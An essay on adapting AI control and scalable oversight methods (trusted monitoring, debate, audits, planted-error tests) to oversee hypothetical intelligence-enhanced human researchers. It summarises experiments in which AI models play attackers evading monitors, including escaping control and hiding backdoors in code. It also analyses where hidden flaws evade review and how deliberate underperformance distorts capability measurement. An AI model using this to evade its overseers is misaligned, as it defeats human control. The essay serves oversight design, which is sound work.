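# Applying AI control and scalable oversight protocols to untrusted enhanced humans

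## Who enhanced researchers would be and why they might need oversight

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) means raising people's problem-solving ability well above what it would otherwise have been, by selecting or changing genes or by intervening in the brain. Enhanced researchers would be people whose ability HIA has raised. Part of the interest in HIA comes from people who fear advanced artificial intelligence. They think AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims are safe for humanity, is too hard for anyone now alive, and they hope enhanced researchers could solve it.

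No enhanced researchers exist. If they did, anyone who wanted to use their work would have to decide whether to trust it. For example, a government might receive a design for a safe AI system that its best experts only partly understood, and it would have to accept the design, reject it or find a way to check it. AI developers already face a version of this problem with their own systems, and the methods researchers have devised for it could be adapted for people.

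### How much enhancement counts as strong

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of HIA, provisionally defines it in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) as any method that makes a living person more intelligent, or that produces future people with a higher expected intelligence than they would have had by default. Strong HIA means a large increase, and he suggests imagining 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius. He defines intelligence broadly, to include judgement, creativity and wisdom but not kindness or conscientiousness. He admits that in practice it would mean IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase.

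The working figure of 30 to 50 IQ points is 2 to 3.3 standard deviations, since IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15 points. Starting from an average score of 100, a gain of 30 points would place a person among the top 1 in 44 or so of the population, and a gain of 50 among about the top 1 in 2,300. Many people with that level of ability already work in science, and a government could hire some of them to check the enhanced researchers. The size of the gain therefore matters less than the capability gap, meaning how far the researcher exceeds the overseer at the task in question. The overseer is the unenhanced person or body that must decide whether to accept the work.

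The gap becomes serious when enhancement adds to a talent that was already rare. In an earlier essay, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen set his target in that range, at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he puts at one in a trillion. He chose it because he expects that creating advanced AI safely will require philosophical work that people today could not finish in the few decades available.

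### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Embryo selection is the one route that customers can already buy. A fertility clinic produces several embryos, a company reads their DNA and ranks them by polygenic score, and the parents choose which to implant. A polygenic score is a sum of thousands of small statistical associations between genetic variants and a trait. The process does not alter the embryos' genomes. Herasight, one of the firms described in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026), screens for IQ among other traits.

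Nucleus Genomics has published the boldest figures. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that, according to the company's whitepaper, the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos should differ by 14.3 IQ points, and choosing the top embryo over an average one gains about 7. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately pick out the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

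Even if these figures are accurate, selecting from a single batch of embryos could not produce enhanced researchers. The best and worst of ten random draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of 14.3 points implies that predicted IQ varies among sibling embryos with a standard deviation of only about 4.6 points. A gain of 30 points would be more than six standard deviations above the average, and parents would need more than ten billion embryos to expect one with that gain.

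Doctors' organisations object to far less ambitious uses. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening at present, and its ethics committee, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders* (2025), ruled out selection for nonmedical traits. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists are divided. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains some reasons for doubt. The scores partly reflect social circumstances that genetically similar people share, and they predict poorly for people unlike those in the training data.

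Benson-Tilsen puts his hopes in germline engineering, which would assemble a favourable genome in cultured cells, by editing or by many rounds of selection, before any embryo exists. A polygenic score that explains a little over 12 percent of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at about one third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This estimate assumes that a correlation found among ordinary genomes still holds for genomes unlike any that have existed, and nobody has tested that assumption. He thinks the main bottleneck is getting the cell into the right epigenomic state, which is still an unsolved laboratory problem. This state consists of the chemical marks that govern which genes are active, and if it is wrong the child will not develop healthily.

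Direct editing of embryos is still laboratory work. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that two American startups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are pursuing it, but that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States and most scientists consider it premature. Origin's founder rules out enhancing intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu* describes a *Nature* study in which researchers changed every copy of one cholesterol-related gene in some one-cell embryos. They also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, embryos whose cells differed from one another, and rare damage to chromosomes. Intelligence involves thousands of genetic variants, so editing for it would multiply the chances of such errors.

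Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's overview optimistically estimates that editing the genes of adult brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations, because much of the brain's development is over by adulthood. Implants that link distant brain regions would probably need more than a million connections. Current devices have fewer than ten thousand, and the electrodes kill neurons. He also lists transplanting neurons and brain emulation, which simulates a scanned brain on a computer. Emulation worries him most because it could produce a humanlike mind with distorted values.

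City News Service's *Super babies?*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the oldest known child born after embryo screening is just over five and that there were hundreds of these children worldwide in 2025. Any who become scientists won't do so for well over a decade, and the screening offered only small gains.

### The proposal to rely on enhanced researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to halt frontier AI development. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, discusses what should happen after a halt and describes enhanced researchers as the most promising option it considers. Under this plan, many of them would work on alignment for years or decades without the pressure of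 a race. The page calls the plan's prospects very uncertain and recommends pursuing other paths alongside it.

The argument depends on researchers' self-knowledge as much as their brilliance. Alchemists sincerely believed that they were close to turning lead into gold, and on this view today's alignment researchers are no better at telling a real solution from an apparent one. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be better at it. They might catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point where the plans they expected to work did work.

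Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that enhanced people would pose a major "human alignment" problem. Enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and the smartest people alive today share everyone else's basic social motives. If Anyone Builds It does concede that people who work on another's behalf may have interests of their own, that this matters much more when the job is to create superintelligence, and that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these problems to be tractable if the enhanced people start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

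These conditions are harder to meet than they look with germline methods, which are the most likely route to a large gain. An embryo has no history of charitable behavior, so an employer could look for altruism only in the adult, after the enhancement, when the candidate may be much better at making a good impression than the interviewer is at seeing through it. Going slowly would have to mean small steps between generations, about twenty years apart. A well-designed institution needs, among other things, a procedure for deciding which of its researchers' results to believe.

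### Reasons for and against distrust

Benson-Tilsen favours HIA, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he tried to list every reason he could think of why HIA might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He warns that he thinks many of the reasons, as he words them, are untrue or wrongly emphasised, though some give him pause.

Several of the objections bear on oversight. HIA aimed at IQ might make people more capable without making them wiser; he compares this to a three-year-old gaining an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. People who choose the technology for themselves or their children might be more willing than most to break norms. Society might be worse at noticing when very able people are mistaken, lying or overconfident. Early enhanced people might also form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and do less to check each other's flaws, while the public trusts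 them too much.

He also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, so nobody can defend it by promising to enhance only good people. He thinks restricting access would be impractical and ethically fraught. An employer could still choose among enhanced adults, but those it turned down could work for somebody else.

Benson-Tilsen makes the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, so more brainpower should help with them, and that wide access to enhancement would strengthen the majority that restrains the few who do harm. The second argument is stronger once enhancement is common, but less reassuring about the first few dozen enhanced researchers, whom an alignment project would hire. Neither side has evidence from strongly enhanced people on whether wisdom rises with ability.

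An overseer does not have to settle the dispute, because treating researchers as untrusted means accepting their work without relying on their honesty or good intentions. Overseers can take this precaution without accusing researchers of bad intent, much as a company can hire outside auditors without accusing its treasurer of theft.

There is also reason to check the work of enhanced researchers who have good intentions. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects handing alignment research to AI systems partly because people can't check whether an AI's proposal is safe or effective. People would have the same trouble with a proposal from an enhanced researcher. Shared human motives make sabotage less likely, but they don't ensure that a difficult argument is correct. Even if enhanced researchers became as reliable as the plan's supporters hope, outsiders could not easily tell. The usual way to find out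 is to try the idea, and with superintelligence a failed trial could kill everyone.

### Four protocols and where they come from

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker party correctly judge the work of a stronger one. AI control is a related set of precautions meant to limit the harm an AI system could do, even if the system has bad aims. A sensible overseer would want some of each.

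Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment by Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to consult. Some applicants want to help, some want only to please, and some want to steal, and a clever thief will interview just as well as an honest candidate. Karnofsky gives a human example of such deception, the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he hid his doping. As a possible solution, Karnofsky suggests that the child could have the candidates criticise one another until only basic facts remained to check.

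Four protocols build on this hope or on older forms of it. All four borrow from courts, audits or refereeing, which people devised to deal with experts whose claims they could not accept without checking.

In trusted monitoring, the overseer has trusted but less able people review the researchers' work before anyone acts on it. This works like a financial audit, in which an auditor who could never run the firm may still notice that its accounts don't add up.

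A prover-verifier scheme requires the researcher to justify each claim in a form a weaker party can check. Mathematicians already have to give referees a proof, and following a proof usually takes less ability than finding it.

In debate, two enhanced experts argue for opposite answers before a less able judge, who picks an answer. The hope is that each side will point out flaws the judge would have missed, as opposing lawyers do in court.

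Rival teams of enhanced researchers can also check each other's results and earn rewards for the faults they find. Peer review by competitors works this way, and it fails if the competitors collude by withholding or softening valid criticism.

How much any of these can achieve depends heavily on whether the work comes in a checkable form.

### The evidence available

Evidence about these protocols has to come from other settings, none of which combines human beings, a large gap in ability and high stakes.

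In some experiments, human experts argue before weaker judges. For example, two people might read a long text and debate it before a judge who has not seen it. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, such a study can measure how often the judge finds it, and it shows how people actually mislead and persuade each other. But the judge usually lacks information or training, and could catch up by reading the text or taking a course, which would not close a gap in ability. The participants also have little to lose.

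Experiments that use AI systems as the stronger party can test wider gaps in ability. A researcher can pair a weak judge with a series of stronger models, repeat the contest thousands of times, and plot how the judge's accuracy changes as the gap grows. These trends probably carry over to people better than the exact percentages do. AI systems have no careers or friendships to protect and no fear of prison, and some of their mistakes come from how developers trained them.

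Records of audits, peer review and courts show how people behave under real incentives over years, when they have time to learn how to get around the rules. They are the best evidence on whether professionals go easy on each other and on what happens when somebody pays them to find fault. They are much weaker evidence of how many errors are missed, because an unnoticed error leaves no record unless someone planted it. The reviewers in these records are also usually about as able as the people they review.

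## Sorting the work by how well it can be checked

Before choosing a protocol, an overseer has to identify what could be wrong with a piece of work and whether any reviewer could detect it. A check that settles whether a theorem is correct may be useless for a research plan, and reviewers have too little time for checks that can't work.

### Four things to guard against

Honest error is probably the most common danger, because enhanced researchers would work on problems hard enough that they would still make many mistakes. Reviewers can catch these mistakes in finished work, since nobody has tried to hide them.

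Reviewers can also find a deliberate flaw in a single result, but they are less likely to catch it than an honest error. Suppose that reviewers notice 95 percent of slips in calculation but only 20 percent of bad assumptions, and that four out of five honest errors are slips in calculation. They will catch 80 percent of honest errors. A researcher who wants a flaw to survive will put it among the assumptions, where reviewers have a 20 percent chance of finding it. An overseer who measures the detection rate only on honest errors will therefore overestimate the protection against sabotage.

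A research agenda can also become slanted over several years. Researchers might favour questions whose answers increase their own influence, or never run the experiment that could disprove their favourite theory. Every paper they publish could be correct, so reviewers who check papers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Someone who looked at all the work together might notice a gap, but only if they already knew which questions deserved study.

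Reviewing researchers' outputs cannot catch findings that they withhold for private use. For example, a researcher might discover a much cheaper way to train AI systems and save it for a company of her own. The overseer would have to learn of it from unexplained spending, a colleague, or another team that makes the same discovery.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Reviewers are much better at finding errors in some kinds of work than in others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy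 to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few could write down the rule they use.

The worrying tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy ones, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An overseer could reduce random errors by hiring more reviewers and taking a majority vote, but when reviewers share a mistaken view, adding more of them only increases confidence in it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that a luminiferous aether carried light waves until experiments and special relativity forced them to abandon the idea. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates tasks that are merely expensive to verify from the other hard ones, a distinction that matters to an overseer with a large budget because more money helps only with the expensive tasks.

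Bowkis and colleagues write about AI research agents, whose errors they expect to be harder to spot than people's. But they argue that hard-to-supervise tasks lead to undetected errors no matter who does them, so their argument also applies to enhanced researchers.

Alignment research is full of these tasks because nobody can directly measure the outcome it aims for, an advanced AI system that behaves well even when it is able to do serious harm. Researchers can't safely put a system in that position to find out, so they measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the advanced system.

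They also have to combine many such results, which may share a weakness. Suppose an overseer starts at even odds on whether a design is safe, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the design is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the design is unsafe falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten share a false assumption that would have made them favour any design, safe or not, the chance that the design is unsafe is about 9 percent. A slanted agenda could produce such evidence even if every calculation were correct.

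In most sciences, later work exposes this sort of mistake. Charlie Griffin, of the same institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment may lack feedback that is both safe and direct. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does to a patient, while testing it on a patient is direct but may kill him. Developers who want an AI system to make money can use intermediate tests, such as letting it trade with pretend money before giving it real money. The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system, and a failure might leave nobody to correct the theory. Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find useful intermediate tests for alignment. Part of the disagreement is over how much experiments on today's systems reveal about much stronger ones.

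### Judging the work and judging how people did it

An overseer who can't assess a result may still be able to assess where it came from. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, draws this distinction in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can examine the book (output-focused evaluation) or ask who wrote it and how (process-focused evaluation). Most judgements mix the two, and the process matters more as the output becomes harder to assess.

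Carlsmith also divides research by how evaluators can judge it. They can judge some work by a number, such as a model's score on a test. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can run more of them, and people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much futurism, evaluators can only think and argue. He considers people's record of judging this work pretty weak, and cites the persistent disagreement in those fields.

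He notes that people often have good evidence that their human colleagues are mostly trying to do good work. Overseers who treat researchers as untrusted can't rely on that evidence, but they could use records that are useful whether or not the researcher is trustworthy: dated notebooks, complete histories of code changes, and predictions registered before data collection. A list of abandoned experiments would help reveal a slanted agenda. Theoretical work leaves the fewest such records, since someone who has an idea on a walk leaves no trace of it until she chooses to write it down.

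A researcher's long record of honest results is weaker evidence of loyalty than it appears, because it covers work that others can check, and a disloyal researcher has a strong reason to be honest on that work.

### Measuring the capability gap

How far an overseer can trust a review depends on the capability gap between its reviewers and the enhanced researchers, so it needs at least a rough measure of that gap. The simplest method is to give both sides questions with known answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) formalises this by modelling each party's accuracy before any discussion as increasing with its capability. If the reviewers answer 55 percent of a set of questions correctly and the enhanced researchers answer 90 percent, the gap on that kind of question is large.

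Finding suitable questions is harder. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources for experiments on oversight: tasks that a specialist can judge and a non-specialist can't, and finished research whose results the solver has not seen. An overseer could adapt the second by withholding some recent results. But questions with known answers are mostly limited to what unenhanced people know, and enhanced researchers might score close to 100 percent on all of them, which would show that the gap was large but not how large.

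Accuracy on questions also measures the wrong skill, or at least only part of the right one. The overseer needs to know how often reviewers would notice a flaw that a researcher was trying to hide, and a contest between the two measures this more directly. The Elo system, devised for chess, turns the results of such contests into ratings. If the overseer has rating G and the researcher has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

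1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a chance of one half. An overseer who is 400 points behind should win about one contest in eleven.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used this system in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to study how oversight fails as the gap widens. They paired AI language models in four games, where a "Guard" tried to keep control and a "Houdini" tried to defeat it. They rated each model separately in each role and plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that also uses Elo scores.

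"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" describes three expected stages in each plot of a model's game rating against its general ability. A model too weak to play gains nothing from small improvements, then its rating rises in a straight line, and finally it levels off when the model plays perfectly. The last stage is encouraging for overseers because a cleverer opponent has no advantage over a perfect player. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer, and a person who can check every line of a proof is in a similar position.

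The experimenters then used the fitted lines to estimate the Guard's chance of success against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
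| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates also allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and they assume the best number of steps for each game. Even then, success generally fell as the gap grew.

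The slopes may be more useful to an overseer than the percentages. In Debate, judges' results improved with ability while debaters' barely did, so it would help to recruit the most capable judges available. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's rating rose faster with ability than the defender's, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote a flawed program that worked. They were no better at getting such a program past the Guard. Human experts would rarely have the weaker models' trouble writing code, so we can probably infer little about people from this slope.

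Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, that they instructed the models to deceive, and that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of intelligence. Elo points also can't be converted into IQ points. Nobody can say whether a researcher enhanced by 50 IQ points would be 100 or 1,000 Elo points ahead of an ordinary expert, and the gap would surely differ from task to task.

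In a human version of nested oversight, people with modest enhancements would check people with larger ones. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80 percent chance of success have only a 51 percent chance overall. The AI version also assumes a model that passes becomes a trusted Guard for the next step, because developers use each trusted model to align its successor. This assumption doesn't hold for people, because checking a person's work doesn't make that person trustworthy.

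A newer experiment gives another reason not to apply figures measured on AI overseers to human ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), an advanced AI model argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar technologies. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards, while weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. Different starting points may explain part of the contrast. The experimenters arranged for about half the people to begin with a false belief about the topic, whereas some AI judges were already right about 85 percent of the time and had less room to improve. As in most such studies, the people also lacked knowledge rather than ability.

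An overseer could measure the gap between reviewers and enhanced researchers with head-to-head contests, but these would be slow and imprecise. If reviewers win 5 contests out of 50, their true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent, or a gap of roughly 220 to 590 Elo points. Enhanced researchers could also lose on purpose to look less capable, so the measured gap is best read as a minimum.

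### Five products sorted

Suppose a team of enhanced researchers proposes a controller meant to keep a powerful AI system within safe limits. They submit a theorem about the controller, a program that implements it, an experiment on small AI models, an argument that the results will hold for a superintelligent system, and a five-year research agenda. The overseer can sort these by how much effort they take to check, how much harm they would do if wrong, and whether anyone could undo that harm.

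| Product | Cost of checking | Harm if wrong | Reversibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Low if a computer can check the proof | High if engineers rely on it | Good until someone builds on it | Require a checkable proof; trusted people review the assumptions |
| Program | Moderate for tests, high for a full reading | High once it controls a real system | Good while it runs in isolation | Trusted monitoring, then release in stages |
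| Experiment | About the cost of running it again | Moderate | Good, if the experiment itself is safe | A rival team repeats it |
| Conceptual argument | Low to read, but reading may not settle it | Possibly catastrophic | None after deployment | Debate, for advice only; refuse it as the sole ground for deployment |
| Five-year agenda | Very high, since results take years | High and slow to appear | Money can move elsewhere, but lost years are gone | Refuse it as a package; approve short stages and fund a rival agenda |

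The decision depends on how the product will be used as well as its type. A program that only draws graphs needs far less scrutiny than the controller. If an error would be catastrophic and permanent and no check is reliable, the overseer should refuse the work however convincing it seems, because very able people could also make a wrong answer convincing.

Preparation can make work easier to check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can mark a competition maths problem with the answer key, and that good test cases make it quick to check a program that would be tedious to read. But an organisation may still skip checks to save money or through negligence, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves. Fixing the checks and their budget before the results arrive would make the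 checks harder to skip.

After a proof has been checked, trusted people still have to compare the theorem's assumptions with the machine that engineers actually build, because the theorem may be true only of an idealised controller.

The program could also pass its tests and still contain a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but when the checks passed despite the defect, they often missed it and remained confident. Professional auditors might do better than these participants, who were trying to finish a task, but the overseer should still require reviewers to look for specific faults instead of just confirming that the program runs.

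Repeating the experiment would expose invented data and many honest errors. But the rival team would miss any flaw in the design because it would copy that too, so it should also be free to change the method.

One reason to refuse the five-year agenda is that experts often disagree about much smaller plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements made after discussion and held with strong confidence, and to 77 percent when these were also limited to pairs with clearly different scores. Even when the researchers agreed, they could be wrong. People who disagree this often about single projects are unlikely to notice a subtle slant across dozens of them.

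Of the five decisions, refusing to rely on the conceptual argument could forfeit the most benefit. Benson-Tilsen wants strongly enhanced people largely for the philosophical work he thinks AI safety needs, and an overseer who can never act on that work loses much of the reason for employing them. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual research is nearly the only kind that matters in alignment, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. He expects that making superintelligence safe will require more of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that a nearer goal, AI systems that safely match the best human alignment researchers, can be reached mostly through experiments. He also notes that some questions that began as pure theory, including whether AI systems might deceive their trainers, later became open to experiment. An overseer can help make conceptual work testable by asking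 the enhanced researchers to derive predictions from their argument about systems that people can already test safely. A failed prediction would be strong evidence against the argument, but a successful one would be weaker evidence for it, since the argument could hold for today's systems and fail for a superintelligent one.

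## Review by trusted unenhanced people

In the controller example, trusted people read the program and check the theorem's assumptions. In what AI developers call trusted monitoring, a weaker but trusted model reviews a stronger model's work and refers the most suspicious items to people. Overseers of enhanced researchers could also borrow methods from auditors, arms inspectors and journal referees. Medical journals have measured how much their referees miss.

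### How a review would run

The overseer must first choose reviewers, and seniority is a poor guide. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at a specialty medical journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted better reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data indicating that a statistical background does help, and suggests calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts. An overseer should run such tests either way, because an editor can rate a review highly without knowing which errors the reviewer missed.

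Someone then ranks incoming work by how suspicious it looks, much as tax authorities pick out odd returns. A result might rank high because it contradicts earlier findings or because the researcher changed the method after seeing the data. Reviewers examine the highest-ranked work and a random sample of the rest.

The random sample protects against researchers who learn what looks suspicious and avoid it. Suppose one of 100 pieces of work is flawed and reviewers have time to examine 20. They take the ten most suspicious and draw ten at random from the other 90. If the ranking puts the flawed piece in the top ten half the time, they have a 56 percent chance of examining it. If the ranking is no better than chance, they have a 20 percent chance, the same as if they had drawn all 20 at random. If the researcher can always keep the flawed piece out of the top ten, the reviewers' chance falls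 to 11 percent, all of it from the random draw.

The overseer should randomly select work for review only after researchers have submitted it, and should keep selecting until the end of the year. If researchers know that reviewers have used up a fixed quota, the remaining work has no protection.

A reviewer who finds a problem escalates it. Reviewers should also escalate steps they can't follow, or they will tend to approve work they don't understand. The researcher answers in writing, and a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's opinion, reads the disputed passage and the answer. If the doubt remains, nobody uses the work.

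Most alarms that reviewers raise will probably be false. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed and reviewers examine a fifth of them, seeing about two flawed pieces and 198 sound ones. If they notice 30 percent of flaws and wrongly object to 10 percent of sound work, they will raise about 20 alarms, and on average fewer than one will be real. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the work again, but very weak evidence of bad intent.

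Reviewers also record what they examined, how long they spent, and how they settled each doubt. If someone later finds a flaw, the overseer can tell from these records whether reviewers never examined the work or examined it and missed the flaw. More sampling would help with the first problem but not the second. Other people can also use the records to re-check the reviewers.

### What sampling catches

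Let q be the audit share, meaning the fraction of the work that reviewers examine, and d the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer who examines a flawed piece notices the flaw. Reviewers catch any one flawed piece with probability qd. If a researcher submits k flawed pieces, each with the same independent chance of discovery, reviewers miss them all with probability (1 − qd)^k. Their chance of catching at least one is therefore

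1 − (1 − qd)^k.

| Audit share (q) | Detection rate (d) | One flaw | Ten flaws | Fifty flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 46% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 72% | over 99% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99% |

Auditing a sample of someone's work is better at catching repeated misconduct than a single act. If reviewers audit 20 percent of the work and detect 30 percent of the flawed pieces they audit, they will almost certainly catch someone who fudges every result, though on average about 16 flawed pieces will get through first. Someone who sabotages one crucial result in a whole career has a 94 percent chance of getting away with it.

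Sampling therefore suits work that people can correct later. Reviewers should read all of something like the controller program, but one reviewer with a 30 percent detection rate will probably miss a given flaw. At least one of five such reviewers would catch it 83 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent.

The reviewers' mistakes probably won't be independent, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer notices 60 percent of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 30 percent of flaws, but five together catch only 49 percent, and no number of reviewers could catch more than 50 percent. The formula for k flaws also overestimates the chance of detection if a researcher learns which kinds of flaw get through and sticks to those.

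### When the threat of an audit deters

An audit that rarely catches anyone can still discourage cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a researcher gains G from a flaw that nobody notices. If reviewers catch it, she loses the gain and suffers a penalty P. Her expected payoff is (1 − qd)G − qdP, so cheating doesn't pay if

P/G > (1 − qd)/qd.

With an audit share of 20 percent and a detection rate of 30 percent, the right-hand side is 0.94/0.06, or about 16. Losing a career could easily be 16 times as bad as missing the benefit of one embellished result. But if a researcher wanted to influence how a superintelligent system behaves, it is hard to think of a penalty 16 times as large as the benefit of succeeding.

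This calculation is a simple case of an inspection game, which models an inspector with limited resources and someone who may profit from breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the theory to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour even when the other side chooses its violations strategically.

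In the simplest such game, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, the other side complies and the inspections find nothing. If the inspector then stops, the other side cheats. The game has an equilibrium only when both sides act at random. The inspector inspects just often enough to make cheating and complying equally attractive:

q = G / (d(G + P)).

The other side cheats with probability c/(dL), where c is the cost of an inspection, d is the detection rate, and L is the harm that catching a violation prevents. A lower detection rate therefore means more inspections and more cheating.

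An overseer can also use these formulas to work out when deterrence is impossible. With a detection rate of 30 percent and a penalty five times the gain, reviewers would have to examine 56 percent of the work. If the penalty were only twice the gain, they would have to examine 111 percent of it, so no audit by one reviewer could deter a purely self-interested cheat. Where deterrence is possible, an overseer can do better than the equilibrium by publicly committing to an audit share slightly above the threshold, because a researcher who believes the commitment has no reason to cheat.

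Research is harder to oversee because a reviewer who finds a flaw often can't tell whether it was deliberate. If the overseer can prove intent in only a quarter of the cases it catches, and punishes only those, the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 16 to about 63 times the gain. Punishing every flaw would bring the ratio back down, but most of the people punished would be honest. Researchers might then avoid the difficult problems they were employed to work on.

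### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

All these calculations need a value for d, the detection rate. To estimate it, someone the overseer trusts inserts known flaws into a piece of work, keeps a sealed list of them, and sends the work through ordinary review. The share of these flaws that reviewers report is the estimate. Reviewers should agree to such tests beforehand, though they needn't know which pieces are tests, and the overseer must remove the flaws before anyone uses the work.

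Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers find 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent. With an audit share of 20 percent, the penalty needed for deterrence could then be anywhere from 10 to 27 times the gain. A planted-error test can also help estimate how many real flaws remain. If the same reviewers found six real flaws, there were probably about 20 in total, so about 14 remain, assuming the real flaws were as easy to find as the planted ones.

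Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting weaknesses in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected detection. Most of the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, so just telling reviewers that someone is testing them may not help much.

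For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent everyone the same three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. Trained reviewers found significantly more soon after the training, but according to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

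Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. This should worry an overseer because assumptions about where a result applies are a good place to hide a flaw.

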